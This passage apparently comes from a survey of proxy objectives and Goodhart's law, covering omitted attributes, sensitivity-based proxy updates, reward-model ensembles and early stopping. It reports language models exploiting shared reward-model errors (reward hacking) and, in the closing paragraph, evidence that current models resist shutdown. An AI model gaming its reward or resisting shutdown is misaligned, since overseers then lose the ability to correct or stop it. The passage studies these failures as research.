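Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a proxy that omits some attributes is safe if the agent can't change those attributes. If the proxy is true utility with every omitted attribute held at its present value, then any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility as long as those attributes don't change. The omitted attributes drop out of the comparison between actions, like any term that is equal for all of them.

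In the happiness example, an agent that must keep beauty at its starting level does much better. From (3, 3) it reaches 6.58, and from (2, 2) it reaches (4, 2), which is worth 6 instead of 4.25.

This also explains why narrow scores often work for small decisions. Whether the hotel assistant answers, searches or asks has little effect on most of what its employer values, so a score can safely ignore those things. If the assistant could also rewrite the company's travel policy, it could affect many more of the things the score ignores.

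The agent has to avoid changing attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to achieve this by penalising any large change to the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain hard to do reliably.

### Changing the proxy over time

A designer can also replace the proxy before it does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell base the replacement on each attribute's *sensitivity*, which is how much true utility rises for each extra unit of the budget spent on that attribute:

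$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

Here U is true utility, C is the cost and s_i is the level of attribute i. At (4, 2) in the happiness example, a small amount of the budget produces four times as much beauty as it would happiness. The designer should therefore switch the proxy to beauty, then stop the agent when the two sensitivities are equal, which happens at the best state.

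With more attributes, the designer repeatedly gives the agent a proxy that contains the most and least sensitive ones, while the agent holds the others fixed. Under the model's assumptions, including Compactness, this leads to the best feasible state. If the agent doesn't hold the other attributes fixed, the designer can still guarantee some improvement by always choosing the most sensitive attributes, as long as the agent wastes nothing and the designer updates the proxy often enough. If the agent might destroy a lot of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only safe choice is to turn the agent off immediately.

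Neth objects that this requires the designer to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, even though designers usually use a proxy because they can't measure some attributes. The method makes more sense when the designer could measure any attribute but can include only a few in the proxy at a time.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tests a simpler way of updating. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns to earn high scores from a reward model. The researchers repeated this process several times, using another model in place of the true reward. Optimising too far did less harm as the reward models got closer to the true reward, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared.

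### Using several proxies

Several proxies can protect an attribute if at least one of them measures it. In the happiness example, suppose one proxy measures x, another measures y, and the agent maximises the lower of the two. It then raises both to 3.32, the best state. But adding more proxies for happiness doesn't protect beauty if none of them measures it.

Language-model developers often average the scores of several reward models, called an *ensemble*. Suppose model i gives answer a the score

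$$S_i(a) = V(a) + c(a) + e_i(a)$$

where V(a) is the answer's true quality, c(a) is an error that all the models share and e_i(a) is an error specific to one model. If the specific errors are independent and equally large on average, averaging four models halves their typical size. The shared error remains in full. As *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains, a language model can still exploit a shared error that varies between answers to the same prompt. Comparing the models doesn't reveal it either, because they all make the same mistake.

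*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of unbiased reward models reduces the problem, but notes that the members of real ensembles often share errors because developers train them all from the same base model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles generalised better when their members' training differed from the first stage onward, rather than only in the final stage. Even in those ensembles, the members shared faults that the language model learned to exploit.

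In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the combined judgement of several evaluators first became more accurate at school mathematics problems. With further training, its accuracy fell while the evaluators' combined score kept rising.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's preferred remedy for public policy is to pursue the best available proxy, stop when true utility starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. In the happiness example, an agent that stopped before giving up any beauty would finish at 6.58. The person in charge only has to notice whether true utility is rising or falling, not measure it.

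Marklund and colleagues give some theoretical support for stopping early. They prove that, under a mild condition, even an objective containing very little information about what people want can be useful if it is well chosen and the agent optimises it only weakly. Developers already limit optimisation by ending training early or by keeping a model close to its earlier behaviour, and quantilization has a similar purpose. The theorem doesn't establish where the limit should be.

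*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a point at which to stop training an agent on a proxy reward. The paper represents the proxy and the true reward as directions, and the stopping point can be derived only if the designer can supply an upper limit on the angle between them. If the limit is too low, training may continue after the true reward has started to fall, and if it is too high, training may stop while more would still have helped.

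Someone who watches the results instead can also be misled. The harm may appear only after a delay, or in something nobody measures. True utility may also fall for an unrelated reason, such as a natural disaster, while the agent is still helping. Stopping the agent works only if it allows people to switch it off. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He thinks that getting agents to allow shutdown is probably easier than finding the right proxy for every state of the world.
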